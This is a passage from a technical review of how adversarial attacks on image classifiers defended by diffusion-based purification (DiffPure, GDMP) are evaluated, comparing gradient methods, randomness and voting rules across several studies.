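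Nie and colleagues also checked for obfuscated gradients. Square Attack, which is query-based, left 85.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the gradient-based attacks. They took this as direct evidence that gradient masking was not a problem. But noise hampers query-based attacks, as with ADP, so one would expect a weak result whether or not the gradients were masked.

In another test, they attacked the diffusion model by itself, trying to make the purified image as different as possible from the input. Accuracy was 85.04% under this attack, compared with 75.91% when they used the same algorithm against the purifier and classifier together. Distorting the purified image as much as possible is therefore less effective than finding a change that the classifier is sensitive to, even if that change alters the image less.

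### The role of randomness

DiffPure adds random noise to the input and again at every reverse step. Nie and colleagues tested the effect of the noise in the reverse steps by replacing the reverse SDE with an ordinary differential equation (ODE). The ODE uses half the score term and adds no fresh noise, but in theory its images have the same distribution at each time. Clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.79%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%.

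Randomness alone was not enough either. Langevin dynamics with the same diffusion model also adds noise at every step, but it uses only the score for clean images and does not add noise to the input first. With the best settings found in a search, its accuracy under attack was 38.54%. Nie and colleagues suggest that the score for clean images works poorly on noisy or attacked inputs.

Fresh noise may explain the 31-point gap between the random and the deterministic reverse process by making the system harder to fool, as Nie and colleagues believed. It may also just make AutoAttack less effective, as Sitawarin and colleagues found with their random transformations. The DiffPure experiment used AutoAttack for both versions, so it does not show how much each effect contributed. Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks stopped falling after five draws per step,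 but Sitawarin and colleagues' results show that an attack can level off like this and still be much weaker than the best attack.

Adding more randomness had little effect. When Nie and colleagues drew $t^*$ at random between 0.085 and 0.115 for each image, accuracy under attack was 72.14%. When they widened the range to between 0.075 and 0.125, it was 69.21%. Both differ from 70.64% by less than the sampling error.

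### Guided purification

The more noise a purifier adds, the more the result may drift away from the input. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, tried to prevent this by steering the reverse process towards the input. Their method, GDMP, appeared in the same month as DiffPure. At each reverse step it noises the input $x_{adv}$ to the current level, giving $x^t_{adv}$, and compares this with the image being purified, $x^t$. It then shifts the mean of the next image by

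$$-s_t\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x^t} D(x^t, x^t_{adv})$$

where $\Sigma$ is the variance of the step, and $D$ is either the mean squared error or a measure of structural difference. The shift makes the two images more alike.

The obvious danger is that the input contains the perturbation, so steering towards it may put the perturbation back. Wang and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the guidance:

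$$s_t = \frac{3a}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ budget, and $a$ is a constant set by experiment. Guidance is strong early in the reverse process, when noise covers the perturbation, and weakens as the image becomes clean. Unlike DiffPure, this formula requires the defender to assume an attack budget.

GDMP also repeats the whole process, adding less noise in each round than DiffPure does. Later rounds are meant to remove what earlier rounds leave behind. On CIFAR-10, GDMP used four rounds of 36 steps in one test and two rounds of 50 steps in another. By the same calculation as for DiffPure, each round adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.06 and 0.09, respectively, on the 0 to 1 scale, compared with 0.17 for DiffPure.

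Zollicoffer and colleagues later argued on theoretical grounds that, for a fixed total number of steps, several short rounds damage the image less than one long round. But this comparison favours short rounds, because $\beta_t$ grows with $t$ and the early steps add the least noise. Four rounds of 36 steps add less than a third of the noise variance of one round of 144, so they may also leave more of the attack in place.

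Wang and colleagues' abstract reports that GDMP reached 90.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.5% on clean images. The attacker ran PGD on the classifier alone, unaware of the purifier. DiffPure lost no measurable accuracy in a similar test, scoring 89.58% on AutoAttack examples made for the bare classifier. Guidance contributed little to GDMP's result, as the unguided version scored 88.74%. The abstract's ImageNet figure, 70.94% at 4/255, was also measured against an attacker unaware of the purifier.

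GDMP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.57% under BPDA with EOT. This is the more relevant figure, but it still depends on an approximate gradient. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that both GDMP and DiffPure scored much lower when Lee and Kim computed the gradients differently, and that GDMP was most robust in those tests with its guidance switched off.

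## Gradient estimates and the measured robustness of diffusion purification

DiffPure's 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from an attack that only approximated the gradient through the purifier. Other groups later attacked the same defense with better gradients and measured about 45%. They still disagree about which parts of an attack matter most, and some of their gradient code may have contained errors.

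The obstacle is memory, as it was for the energy-based purifier. With ordinary differentiation, Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory, but DiffPure takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

### Four ways to compute the gradient

When BPDA replaces the purifier with the identity function in the backward pass, it needs little more memory than an attack on the classifier alone, but its gradient is only a rough approximation.

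Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. Suppose the purifier moves the image $x$ along a path with drift $f$, and let $a = \partial L/\partial x$ be the gradient of the loss at some point on that path. As the purification time $s$ advances, $a$ changes according to

$$\frac{da}{ds} = -\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top} a$$

The attacker solves this equation while retracing the path from the purified image. With infinitely small steps the result would be exact, but with finite steps the retraced path drifts from the original. For example, suppose each forward step shrinks a value by a tenth, so 1 becomes 0.9. The backward step adds back a tenth of 0.9, which gives 0.99 instead of 1. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, the original 1 has become 0.37. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for images that the defense never produced.

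Lee and Kim proposed computing gradients through a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise as the defense in fewer, larger steps. The shorter process fits in memory, so the attacker can differentiate through it and get an exact gradient, though for a slightly different purifier. For DiffPure, they used 20 steps of 0.005 in place of 100 steps of 0.001, and then tested the resulting images on the full defense.

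Checkpointing, the method Du and colleagues used on the energy-based purifier, gives the exact gradient of the defense as it runs. Storing the image after each of 100 steps takes only about 1.2 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time with its internal results, applying the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t} = \Big(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

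and discarding those results before moving on. The cost is that every step runs twice. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, presented a version of this technique under the name segment-wise forwarding-backwarding. Its memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, while ordinary differentiation ran out of memory before 30.

Du and colleagues timed three of these methods against DiffPure on the same hardware. An attack took about 4 minutes per image with the surrogate, 18 with checkpointing and 23 with the adjoint method. The adjoint method was both slower and less accurate than checkpointing.

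### The first re-evaluation

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD, averaging 20 draws at each step, and varied only how the gradient was computed. Accuracy under attack was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the surrogate.

They also compared the adjoint method with exact gradients on a deterministic version of DiffPure with only ten steps, few enough to differentiate directly. Accuracy under attack was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients, so about half of the apparent robustness came from the adjoint method. The method does not always fail this badly, since Nie and colleagues had measured 39.86% for their own deterministic version. But when Du and colleagues reran the adjoint attack on the random version with a small sample of images, accuracy was 88.33%. Results with this method seem to depend heavily on the solver and its settings.

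The adjoint method can even reverse the conclusion about whether a defense improves robustness. SODEF, a non-diffusion defense, adds a layer defined by a differential equation to a classifier. The classifier alone was 53.69% accurate under AutoAttack. With SODEF, Lee and Kim measured 57.76% using adjoint gradients but only 49.28% using exact ones, so the defense had made the classifier less robust.

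For GDMP, the guided purifier with four rounds of 36 steps, the earlier evaluation had used BPDA. Lee and Kim repeated it and measured 75.59%. Their surrogate, with six denoising steps per round, left 24.06%. They tested three versions of GDMP that differ only in how they steer the image towards the input:

| Guidance | No attack (%) | BPDA (%) | PGD with surrogate gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
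| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

The three look equally robust under BPDA, but with better gradients their measured robustness differs by more than 30 points, and the version with the highest clean accuracy is the least robust.

A surrogate that is too coarse also gives a weak attack. DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 46.84% with 20 surrogate steps, 50.12% with ten and 62.93% with four. On ImageNet, where memory limited Lee and Kim to ten steps, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 kept 38.71% accuracy under the attack, only slightly below the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported. Lee and Kim's own purifier, which uses eight rounds and 470 denoising steps in total, was 88.40% accurate under BPDA and between 55.82% and 62.73% accurate in the main attack tests, which varied the number of rounds and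 steps in the surrogate. The surrogate that produced the lowest figure had only seven steps, so an exact gradient may reduce accuracy well below 55.82%.

Lee and Kim also found that the choice of attack mattered as much as the gradient. With the same surrogate and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. PGD took 200 steps and AutoAttack 100, but that difference probably doesn't explain a gap of 17 points. AutoAttack had also done badly against Sitawarin and colleagues' random transformations.

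### DiffAttack's extra loss

Kang and colleagues suspected that even a correct gradient would be of little use. DiffPure's 100 denoising steps form a chain of thousands of layers, so the signal from the classifier could vanish or explode before it reaches the input. A loss at intermediate steps would have a shorter distance to travel. The classifier cannot supply one, because the images there are still noisy and it has seen only clean ones. DiffAttack therefore compares each image $x_t$ from the noising process with the image $x'_t$ at the same noise level on the way back, and tries to drive them apart:

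$$\max \; L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss, $d$ is a distance, and $\alpha(t)$ and $\lambda$ are weights. Kang and colleagues prove a bound that links a large gap between the two distributions of images to a large error in the estimated score. The attack tries to make the diffusion model reconstruct the image badly, in the hope that the classifier then misclassifies it.

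Against DiffPure, DiffAttack lowered accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and from 40.93% to 28.13% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at 4/255. DiffAttack's extra loss worked best when applied across the whole diffusion process instead of only the first or last third. But the main comparisons were with other attacks and did not include DiffAttack without this loss. DiffAttack also keeps optimizing images that the classifier has already misclassified once, which should help against a randomized defense regardless of the loss.

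The figures are also less precise than they look. All nine robust accuracies that Kang and colleagues report against DiffPure are multiples of 1/64, which suggests they used 64 test images. The standard error would then be about six percentage points.

### Exact gradients and longer attacks

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure using ordinary PGD with checkpointing. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy on 512 images was 45.83%. Accuracy was 45.64% with 40 draws and 46.16% with 400 steps, so a longer attack of the same kind would probably not have lowered it much further.

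They also varied the number of denoising steps in a deterministic version of the purifier. With 100 steps, it was 93.50% accurate without an attack and 41.21% accurate under attack. With a single step, the figures were 91.80% and 41.41%. The long chain of steps that made DiffPure hard to differentiate therefore did not make this version more robust.

Using fewer steps lowered the random version's clean accuracy, to only 68.75% with five steps, because a few large random steps leave the picture noisy. This may be why Lee and Kim's four-step surrogate worked badly against DiffPure, while one of the same length worked almost as well as the exact gradient against the deterministic version.

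Nie and colleagues had found the random version 31 points more robust than the deterministic one and took this as evidence for the value of randomness. Under the stronger attack, at 100 steps, the difference was less than five points because accuracy for the random version fell sharply.

### Errors in the gradient code

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the backward pass repeats what the forward pass did. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examines earlier implementations and describes several ways this can go wrong.

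One source of error in the gradient is rounding of the time values. The widely used solver library torchsde converts the starting time to its own number format. If the checkpointing code doesn't make the same conversion, the backward pass calls the score network at slightly different times from the forward pass. For one CIFAR-10 picture, Kassis and colleagues found that the resulting gradient error grew with the length of the process and, at DiffPure's usual setting, was as large as the true gradient. They think several earlier attacks probably had this fault, but they measured its effect only in their own code.

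Another fault is drawing new noise on the backward pass. In plain DiffPure this hardly matters, because each step adds the noise as a constant, which drops out of the derivative. It can matter in guided purifiers such as GDMP, which may use random noise to compute the guidance.

Guidance causes a bigger problem. In GDMP, the input affects the result through the guidance at every step as well as through the starting image. If each step is $x_{t-1} = h_t(x_t, x)$, the full gradient for one round is

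$$\nabla_x L = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t^*}} + \sum_{t}\Big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x}\Big)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

Basic checkpointing computes only the first term. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software does not keep by default. For one image and 36 steps, leaving out the guidance term produced an error whose norm was more than 10,000 times that of the true gradient.

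A later purifier, MimicDiffusion, starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no meaningful gradient. Its designers reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradients in their attack and measured 25.78%, even though the defense took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

The last problem is that most earlier attacks averaged the gradient over too few draws, usually 10 to 20. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient for one image 20 times and measured how much the results differed. The differences kept shrinking as they increased the number of draws per average, up to about 64. They purified copies of the image in parallel, which let them average 128 draws in about 53 seconds, compared with about 36 minutes one at a time.

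Against only ten steps of AutoAttack, with these corrections and 128 draws, DiffPure was 48.05% accurate and GDMP 19.53%. Another group had also used AutoAttack with checkpointed gradients and measured 62.11% for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in that group's gradients. The number of draws may explain part of it, since Lee and Kim measured a similar 63.60% using AutoAttack with 20 draws. But a 25-point gap remained when Kassis and colleagues copied the other group's settings and counted an image as robust only if 20 purifications all gave the right label.

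It is less clear how much exact gradients improve on a good surrogate. Kassis and colleagues quote Lee and Kim's results as 48.28% for DiffPure and 24.53% for GDMP, which are the averages plus one standard deviation. Compared with the averages, Kassis and colleagues' exact-gradient attack was about one percentage point weaker on DiffPure and four and a half points stronger on GDMP. In a direct comparison using majority votes, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% under exact gradients and 43.75% under the surrogate, a difference of 11 images out of 256.

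Du and colleagues found a larger advantage for exact gradients. They checked that their checkpointed gradients matched directly computed ones to within about one part in a million, then ran 100-step attacks on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Under PGD with these gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 43.53% when they purified each attacked image once and 41.76% when they averaged the classifier's scores over 50 purifications. Under the surrogate attack, it was 50.39% and 50.59%, respectively. On 100 ImageNet images, exact gradients reduced accuracy with a ResNet-50 to 24%, compared with the 38.71% that Lee and Kim had measured using a short surrogate.

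### Which figures are comparable

The table lists the main results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All the classifiers are WideResNets, and the two numbers give their depth and width. "Draws" is the number of random purifications averaged at each attack step.

| Defense | Evaluation | Classifier | Gradient | Attack | Draws | Judged by | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Nie and colleagues | 28-10 | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 20 | One purification | 70.64 |
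| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | Adjoint | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | One purification | 74.38 |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | Surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 steps | 20 | One purification | 63.60 |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | One purification | 46.84 |
| DiffPure | Lee and Kim | 70-16 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | One purification | 51.13 |
| DiffPure | Kang and colleagues | 28-10 | Disputed | DiffAttack | Several | One purification | 46.88 |
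| DiffPure | Li and colleagues | 70-16 (inferred) | Checkpointed | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | One purification | 45.83 |
| DiffPure | Kassis and colleagues | 28-10 | Checkpointed | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 128 | One purification | 48.05 |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 28-10 | Checkpointed | APGD, 100 steps | 20 | One purification | 45.69 |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 28-10 | Checkpointed | APGD, 100 steps | 20 | Average of 50 | 42.75 |
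| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 28-10 | Checkpointed | PGD, 100 steps | 20 | One purification | 43.53 |
| DiffPure | Du and colleagues | 28-10 | Checkpointed | PGD, 100 steps | 20 | Average of 50 | 41.76 |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | BPDA | BPDA, 100 steps | 20 | One purification | 75.59 |
| GDMP | Lee and Kim | 28-10 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 20 | One purification | 24.06 |
| GDMP | Kassis and colleagues | 28-10 | Checkpointed | AutoAttack, 10 steps | 128 | One purification | 19.53 |

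Lee and Kim's two PGD rows for the 28-10 classifier are the cleanest comparison, because only the gradient differs. Their 51.13% should be compared with the 45.83% reported by Li and colleagues, who compared their result with earlier figures for the 70-16 classifier. The two attacks used the same number of steps and draws, so the gap of about five points is a fair estimate of how much an attack gains from using exact gradients instead of a surrogate.

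The single-purification results with checkpointing range from 43.53% to 48.05% and agree within sampling error. The tests used 256 to 512 images, so each figure has a standard error of two to three points. Averages over 50 purifications are not directly comparable with these results, because averaging changes the defense. In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from about 89% to 93%.

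DiffAttack's accuracy figure of 46.88% is the hardest to interpret. When Du and colleagues ran its code and purified the finished adversarial images again, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with the average of 50. They think the original figure was too low because it counted errors during the attack, some of which came from unlucky random draws.

### Does the extra loss help?

Both later groups conclude that DiffAttack's extra loss weakens an attack. Kassis and colleagues have the better evidence, because they compared DiffAttack with AutoAttack using their own corrected gradients for both. Under majority vote, both attacks left DiffPure with 39.45% accuracy. On GDMP, the extra loss lowered accuracy from 16.8% to 14.45%, a difference of six images. On ImageNet with the DeiT-S classifier, accuracy was 42.21% with the extra loss and 32.81% without it.

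They also argue from a theorem that an ordinary attack already steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier gets wrong, so the attack needs no separate term for this. The theorem relies on the fact that the average of many sampled gradients approaches the true gradient of the expected loss. That holds for any differentiable random preprocessor, and it does not establish that following this gradient is the fastest way to an adversarial example.

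Du and colleagues report 55.49% for DiffAttack and 45.69% for their own attack, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the attacks differ in both gradient and loss. Kang and colleagues present their segment-wise gradients as part of DiffAttack for both kinds of diffusion purifier, but Kassis and colleagues report that DiffAttack used the adjoint method against DiffPure, as do Du and colleagues. Du and colleagues also describe the extra loss as a gradient approximation, although adding a term to the loss only changes what the attack maximizes.

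These findings can all be right if the extra loss compensates for a poor gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, accuracy was 88.33% under the plain adjoint attack and 55.49% under DiffAttack, although the samples differed and DiffAttack changes more than the loss. When the gradient is accurate, the extra term may only divert the attack from the classifier. Nie and colleagues had already found that distorting the purified image as much as possible was a weaker attack than targeting the classifier's prediction. The best current evidence favours leaving the term out when exact gradients are available.

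### How much of the original figure came from weak gradients

A stronger attack lowers DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.64% to about 45%, so roughly 25 points, or a little over a third of the original figure, came from the weakness of the first evaluation. The large drop came from using PGD and better gradients together, or from giving AutoAttack many more draws. When Lee and Kim kept AutoAttack and replaced only the adjoint method with their surrogate, accuracy fell just seven points, to 63.60%. Switching to PGD while keeping the adjoint method did not lower accuracy at all.

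The effect was smaller for $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 0.5. Nie and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 78.58%. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% with their PGD attack, while Du and colleagues measured 70.00% with one purification and 77.65% when averaging over 50. DiffAttack lowered accuracy to 64.06%, probably on a small sample. GDMP, by contrast, lost about 50 of the 75 points measured with BPDA.

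The correction reverses the comparison with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure was about five points more accurate than the best adversarially trained network of the same type. In Lee and Kim's PGD tests, networks of that type were about 65% to 66% accurate, so DiffPure is now about 20 points behind. Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained network doesn't help either. One such network's accuracy under PGD fell from 69.03% to 58.24% with a diffusion purifier in front of it.

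DiffPure still protects an ordinary classifier, which would otherwise have almost no accuracy under these attacks. But the 45% is an upper bound, and it applies when the attacker gets only one try against a randomized defense. Under the stricter rule that all ten purifications must give the correct label, Kassis and colleagues measured 17.19% accuracy.

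## Randomness and the measured robustness of diffusion purification

DiffPure produces a different purified image on every run, so an attacked image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. Suppose 10% of an image's purifications lead to a wrong label. An attacker who submits the image once succeeds 10% of the time, but one who can submit it ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and returns the most frequent label, the attack works about once in 7,000 attempts.

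Each of these situations has its own evaluation rule. If a purification fails with probability $p$:

- Single-purification evaluation judges the image by one random run, which gives the correct label with probability $1-p$.
- Worst-case robustness over $N$ purifications counts the image as robust only if all $N$ runs give the correct label, which happens with probability $(1-p)^N$.
- Majority vote combines the $N$ runs into one decision and counts the image as robust if the most frequent label is correct.

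The table shows how often the attack succeeds with ten purifications, assuming that all failures give the same wrong label and that this label needs six votes to win.

| Purifications that fail (%) | One try (%) | At least one of ten (%) | Majority of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | under 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 65 | under 0.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 97 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | over 99.9 | 63 |
| 90 | 90 | over 99.9 | 99.8 |

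How much scores differ between the rules depends on how a purifier's failures are distributed across images. A purifier that always fails on half of the attacked images and never on the rest scores 50% in single-purification evaluation, and so does one that fails half of the time on every image. Under the worst-case rule with ten purifications, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 0.1%. A deterministic defense, such as an adversarially trained network, gets the same score under all three rules.

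One purification run cannot show how often a given image fails, which is why Kassis and colleagues call single-purification evaluation statistically invalid. Over several hundred images, however, the errors average out, and the result is a fair estimate of how often a single try succeeds. It cannot show whether a few images always fail or many sometimes fail.

### Attackers who try again

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who keep submitting the same image to a randomized defense until the model misclassifies it. They called the advantage gained from these repeated attempts the "nag factor". The attacker needs to see only the predicted label.

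They compared a random classifier with a version that always uses the same random draw. On the first try, the two are equally accurate on average. With more tries, the random classifier becomes more likely to make at least one mistake, while the fixed version always repeats its first answer. The effect appeared even in randomized smoothing at its usual setting, which takes a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input.

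In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the designers of GDMP, applied the argument to diffusion purifiers. Their example is a login system, where an attacker needs to succeed only once. They proved that an unbiased estimate of the risk from $M$ attempts requires at least $M$ purifications per image. For images on which purification fails 10% of the time, for instance, testing each image once suggests on average that 90% survive ten attempts, when the true figure is 35%.

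The tests used 512 CIFAR-10 images, ten purifications per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The average in the table measures the same thing as single-purification evaluation, but with less noise.

| Attack on DiffPure | Average over ten purifications (%) | Worst case over ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98 | 76.56 |
| BPDA | 70.74 | 36.72 |
| AutoAttack with DiffAttack's extra loss | 57.60 | 33.79 |
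| PGD | 52.73 | 31.05 |
| DiffHammer | 42.54 | 22.66 |

Without an attack, DiffPure labels 76.56% of the images correctly in all ten runs and mislabels the rest at least once. The worst-case figure of 22.66% should therefore be compared with 76.56%, not with the usual clean accuracy of about 90%. Under DiffHammer, 46.3% of the images were mislabeled in some of the ten runs and labeled correctly in others, so DiffPure behaves partly like the erratic purifier in the example.

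Adding DiffPure to a robust classifier also hurts robust accuracy more when the attacker can resubmit inputs. One adversarially trained network had 60.0% robust accuracy on its own. When DiffPure purified the network's inputs, Wang and colleagues measured an average of about 52% to 54%, depending on the attack, and a worst case of about 35%.

### When averaged gradients cancel

DiffHammer is also a new attack. Averaging gradients with EOT works well if one perturbation can fool most purifications, but Wang and colleagues argue that this is often not true of diffusion purifiers. For example, brightening a region might fool half of the purifications and darkening it might fool the other half. Either change would help the attacker, but the averaged gradients cancel. They suggest that variety within classes may be the cause. Making a cat look like one breed of dog is easier than making it look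 like all breeds at once, but different purifications may pull the image towards different breeds.

They prove that averaging is the worse strategy when the best perturbations for two groups of purifications are far enough apart. The proof assumes that each group's loss has a single smooth peak, which is not true of real networks, so only experiments can show how much the problem matters.

At each step, DiffHammer draws ten purifications and estimates the probability $q_i$ that purification $i$ belongs to the largest group that one perturbation can fool. It then weights the gradients by these probabilities. To save time, it computes the classifier's gradient $\nabla_i$ at each purified image but sends the weighted sum back through only one representative purification $\hat g$:

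$$\sum_i q_i\, J_{g_i}^\top \nabla_i \;\approx\; J_{\hat g}^\top \sum_i q_i \nabla_i$$

This replaces ten slow backward passes with one. Backpropagating each gradient through its own purification run would have lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by only another 3.5 points.

It is less clear that the weighting itself helps. Kassis and colleagues found errors in the gradient code shared by DiffHammer and competing attacks, and reran the attacks with corrected gradients, using ten purifications and 256 images.

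| Attack | DiffPure, worst case (%) | DiffPure, majority vote (%) | GDMP, worst case (%) | GDMP, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| AutoAttack, exact gradients | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| DiffHammer, corrected gradients | 10.16 | 38.28 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

Against majority vote, DiffHammer was no better than AutoAttack on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. The worst-case difference on DiffPure is 18 images out of 256, more than chance would usually produce, although Kassis and colleagues attribute the worst-case differences to chance. The difference also fits DiffHammer's design, since an attack that concentrates on one vulnerable group of purifications could easily break one run in ten without breaking most runs.

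In the table, DiffPure's robust accuracy under BPDA is 33% if one failure in ten counts as a successful attack and 72% if it does not.

### How much a vote helps

A majority vote roughly doubles DiffPure's measured robustness compared with the worst-case rule. On ImageNet at 4/255, with eight purifications and a WideResNet-50-2, it raised accuracy under attack from 12.11% to 29.69%. Kassis and colleagues propose majority voting as the standard way to use diffusion purifiers.

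Wang and colleagues point out that the vote multiplies the running time of an already slow defense. It also makes a random defense behave more like a deterministic one, which may lose some of the benefit of randomness. For example, a vote protects an image on which the defense fails in 30% of runs, but it turns a 90% failure rate into near-certain failure.

This may explain why, in Du and colleagues' tests, averaging over 50 purifications slightly lowered DiffPure's accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but raised it under the weaker $\ell_2$ attack. The $\ell_\infty$ attack had probably pushed most of the vulnerable images past the halfway point, while the $\ell_2$ attack had left many below it.

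### The case against stopping at the first failure

Du and colleagues object that counting the first failed purification overstates the attack's effectiveness. Suppose purification fails on 2% of runs for a given image, whatever the attacker does. An attack that purifies the image once at each of 100 steps and stops at the first failure will still count as successful 87% of the time.

They propose to treat the defended system as a single deterministic classifier, the average over all possible purifications:

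$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[f(g_r(x))\big]$$

This average cannot be computed exactly, so they estimate it by averaging the class scores of 50 purifications. They also separate the attack from the test by saving the attack's final image and purifying it afresh during evaluation. In three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. For the energy-based purifier, checking saved images took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes to rerun the whole evaluation.

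The objection applies to the worst-case figures above. DiffHammer checks ten purifications at every step and reports the lowest robustness at any step, so over 150 steps one image can be purified up to 1,500 times. Kassis and colleagues also check at every step and stop once the attack succeeds. The figures of 22.66% and 17.19% may well be lower than the share of images whose final version would survive ten fresh purifications.

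Majority voting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. An image that fails on 30% of runs loses a vote of ten about 5% of the time, so it will almost certainly lose at least once if an attack takes 100 votes. Still, the 39.45% under majority vote is close to the 42.75% and 41.76% that Du and colleagues measured with fresh purifications, despite differences in classifier and attack. The two groups disagree about method, but both results suggest that DiffPure with many purifications per image classifies about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly.

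A worst-case figure depends on the number of purifications, so the two must be reported together. An image that fails on 2% of runs has an 82% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure, but only an 8% chance of getting through 128. For MimicDiffusion, the purifier that starts from pure noise, Kassis and colleagues report a worst-case figure of 2.73% over 128 purifications, which is not comparable with the ten-purification figures for DiffPure.

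### Low-frequency changes

Kassis and colleagues then looked for an attack that would also defeat the vote. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately, producing fine speckle that the purifier's noise easily covers. The researchers expected smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels to survive better.

Their attack first adds a change $\delta$ to the image, then passes the result through a chain of smoothing filters. Each filter replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights differ from pixel to pixel, and the attack optimizes them together with $\delta$. If $h$ is the chain of filters, the attack minimizes

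$$\ell\big(h(x+\delta)\big) + c\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\, h(x+\delta)) - 0.05,\; 0\big)$$

where $\ell$ falls as the defended system becomes more likely to give a wrong label. LPIPS measures how differently a neural network responds to two pictures, as a stand-in for how different they look to a person. The attack discards any picture with a score above 0.05, a threshold that earlier research had used for changes people do not notice.

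DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 2.73% and 3.13%, even with a vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet it was 0% for all three classifiers. GDMP scored at most 0.39% on either dataset.

These figures are not comparable with the 39.45% because the attacks had different limits. The low-frequency attack does not restrict each pixel to a change of 8/255, and a smooth shift in colour or brightness can far exceed that while keeping the LPIPS score low. The drop therefore reflects both a better method and a different set of allowed images. Separating the two effects would require running an ordinary attack under the LPIPS limit or holding the low-frequency attack to 8/255.

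The attack also reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0.78% when the classifier behind it was adversarially trained. This suggests that the LPIPS limit is loose enough to let an attack fool almost any current classifier, so the result may not reveal a weakness specific to purification. It still counts against the hope that purifiers would resist unanticipated kinds of attack, which Nie and colleagues had presented as one of DiffPure's main advantages.

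### What DiffBreak's theorem shows

The theorem that Kassis and colleagues cite against DiffAttack's extra loss is also meant to refute the idea that diffusion purifiers project images onto the natural distribution. According to the theorem, an ordinary gradient attack takes control of the whole reverse process, adversarially aligning the weights $\theta$ of the score network at every step so as to maximize

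$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[\Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid \hat x)\big]$$

over the purified images $\hat x$.

The network's weights do not change during the attack. The notation $\theta_x$ stands for the same network responding to a particular input $x$, so the claim is that changing the input changes the purification path. The proof expresses the expected loss as an average over all purification paths and moves the derivative inside that average. It shows that the exact gradient, averaged over enough draws, points in the direction that raises the expected probability of a wrong label.

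DiffPure's vulnerability is an experimental finding. The theorem cannot show that a purifier is vulnerable, because it would also hold for a perfect purifier that returned the same correct picture for every input within the attacker's budget. In that case the gradient would be zero and no attack could succeed.

The theorem also does not show that attacked purifiers produce unnatural images. Kassis and colleagues quote an earlier result that an ideal diffusion model would return the image $\hat x$ with a probability proportional to

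$$p(\hat x)\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat x - x\|^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\Big)$$

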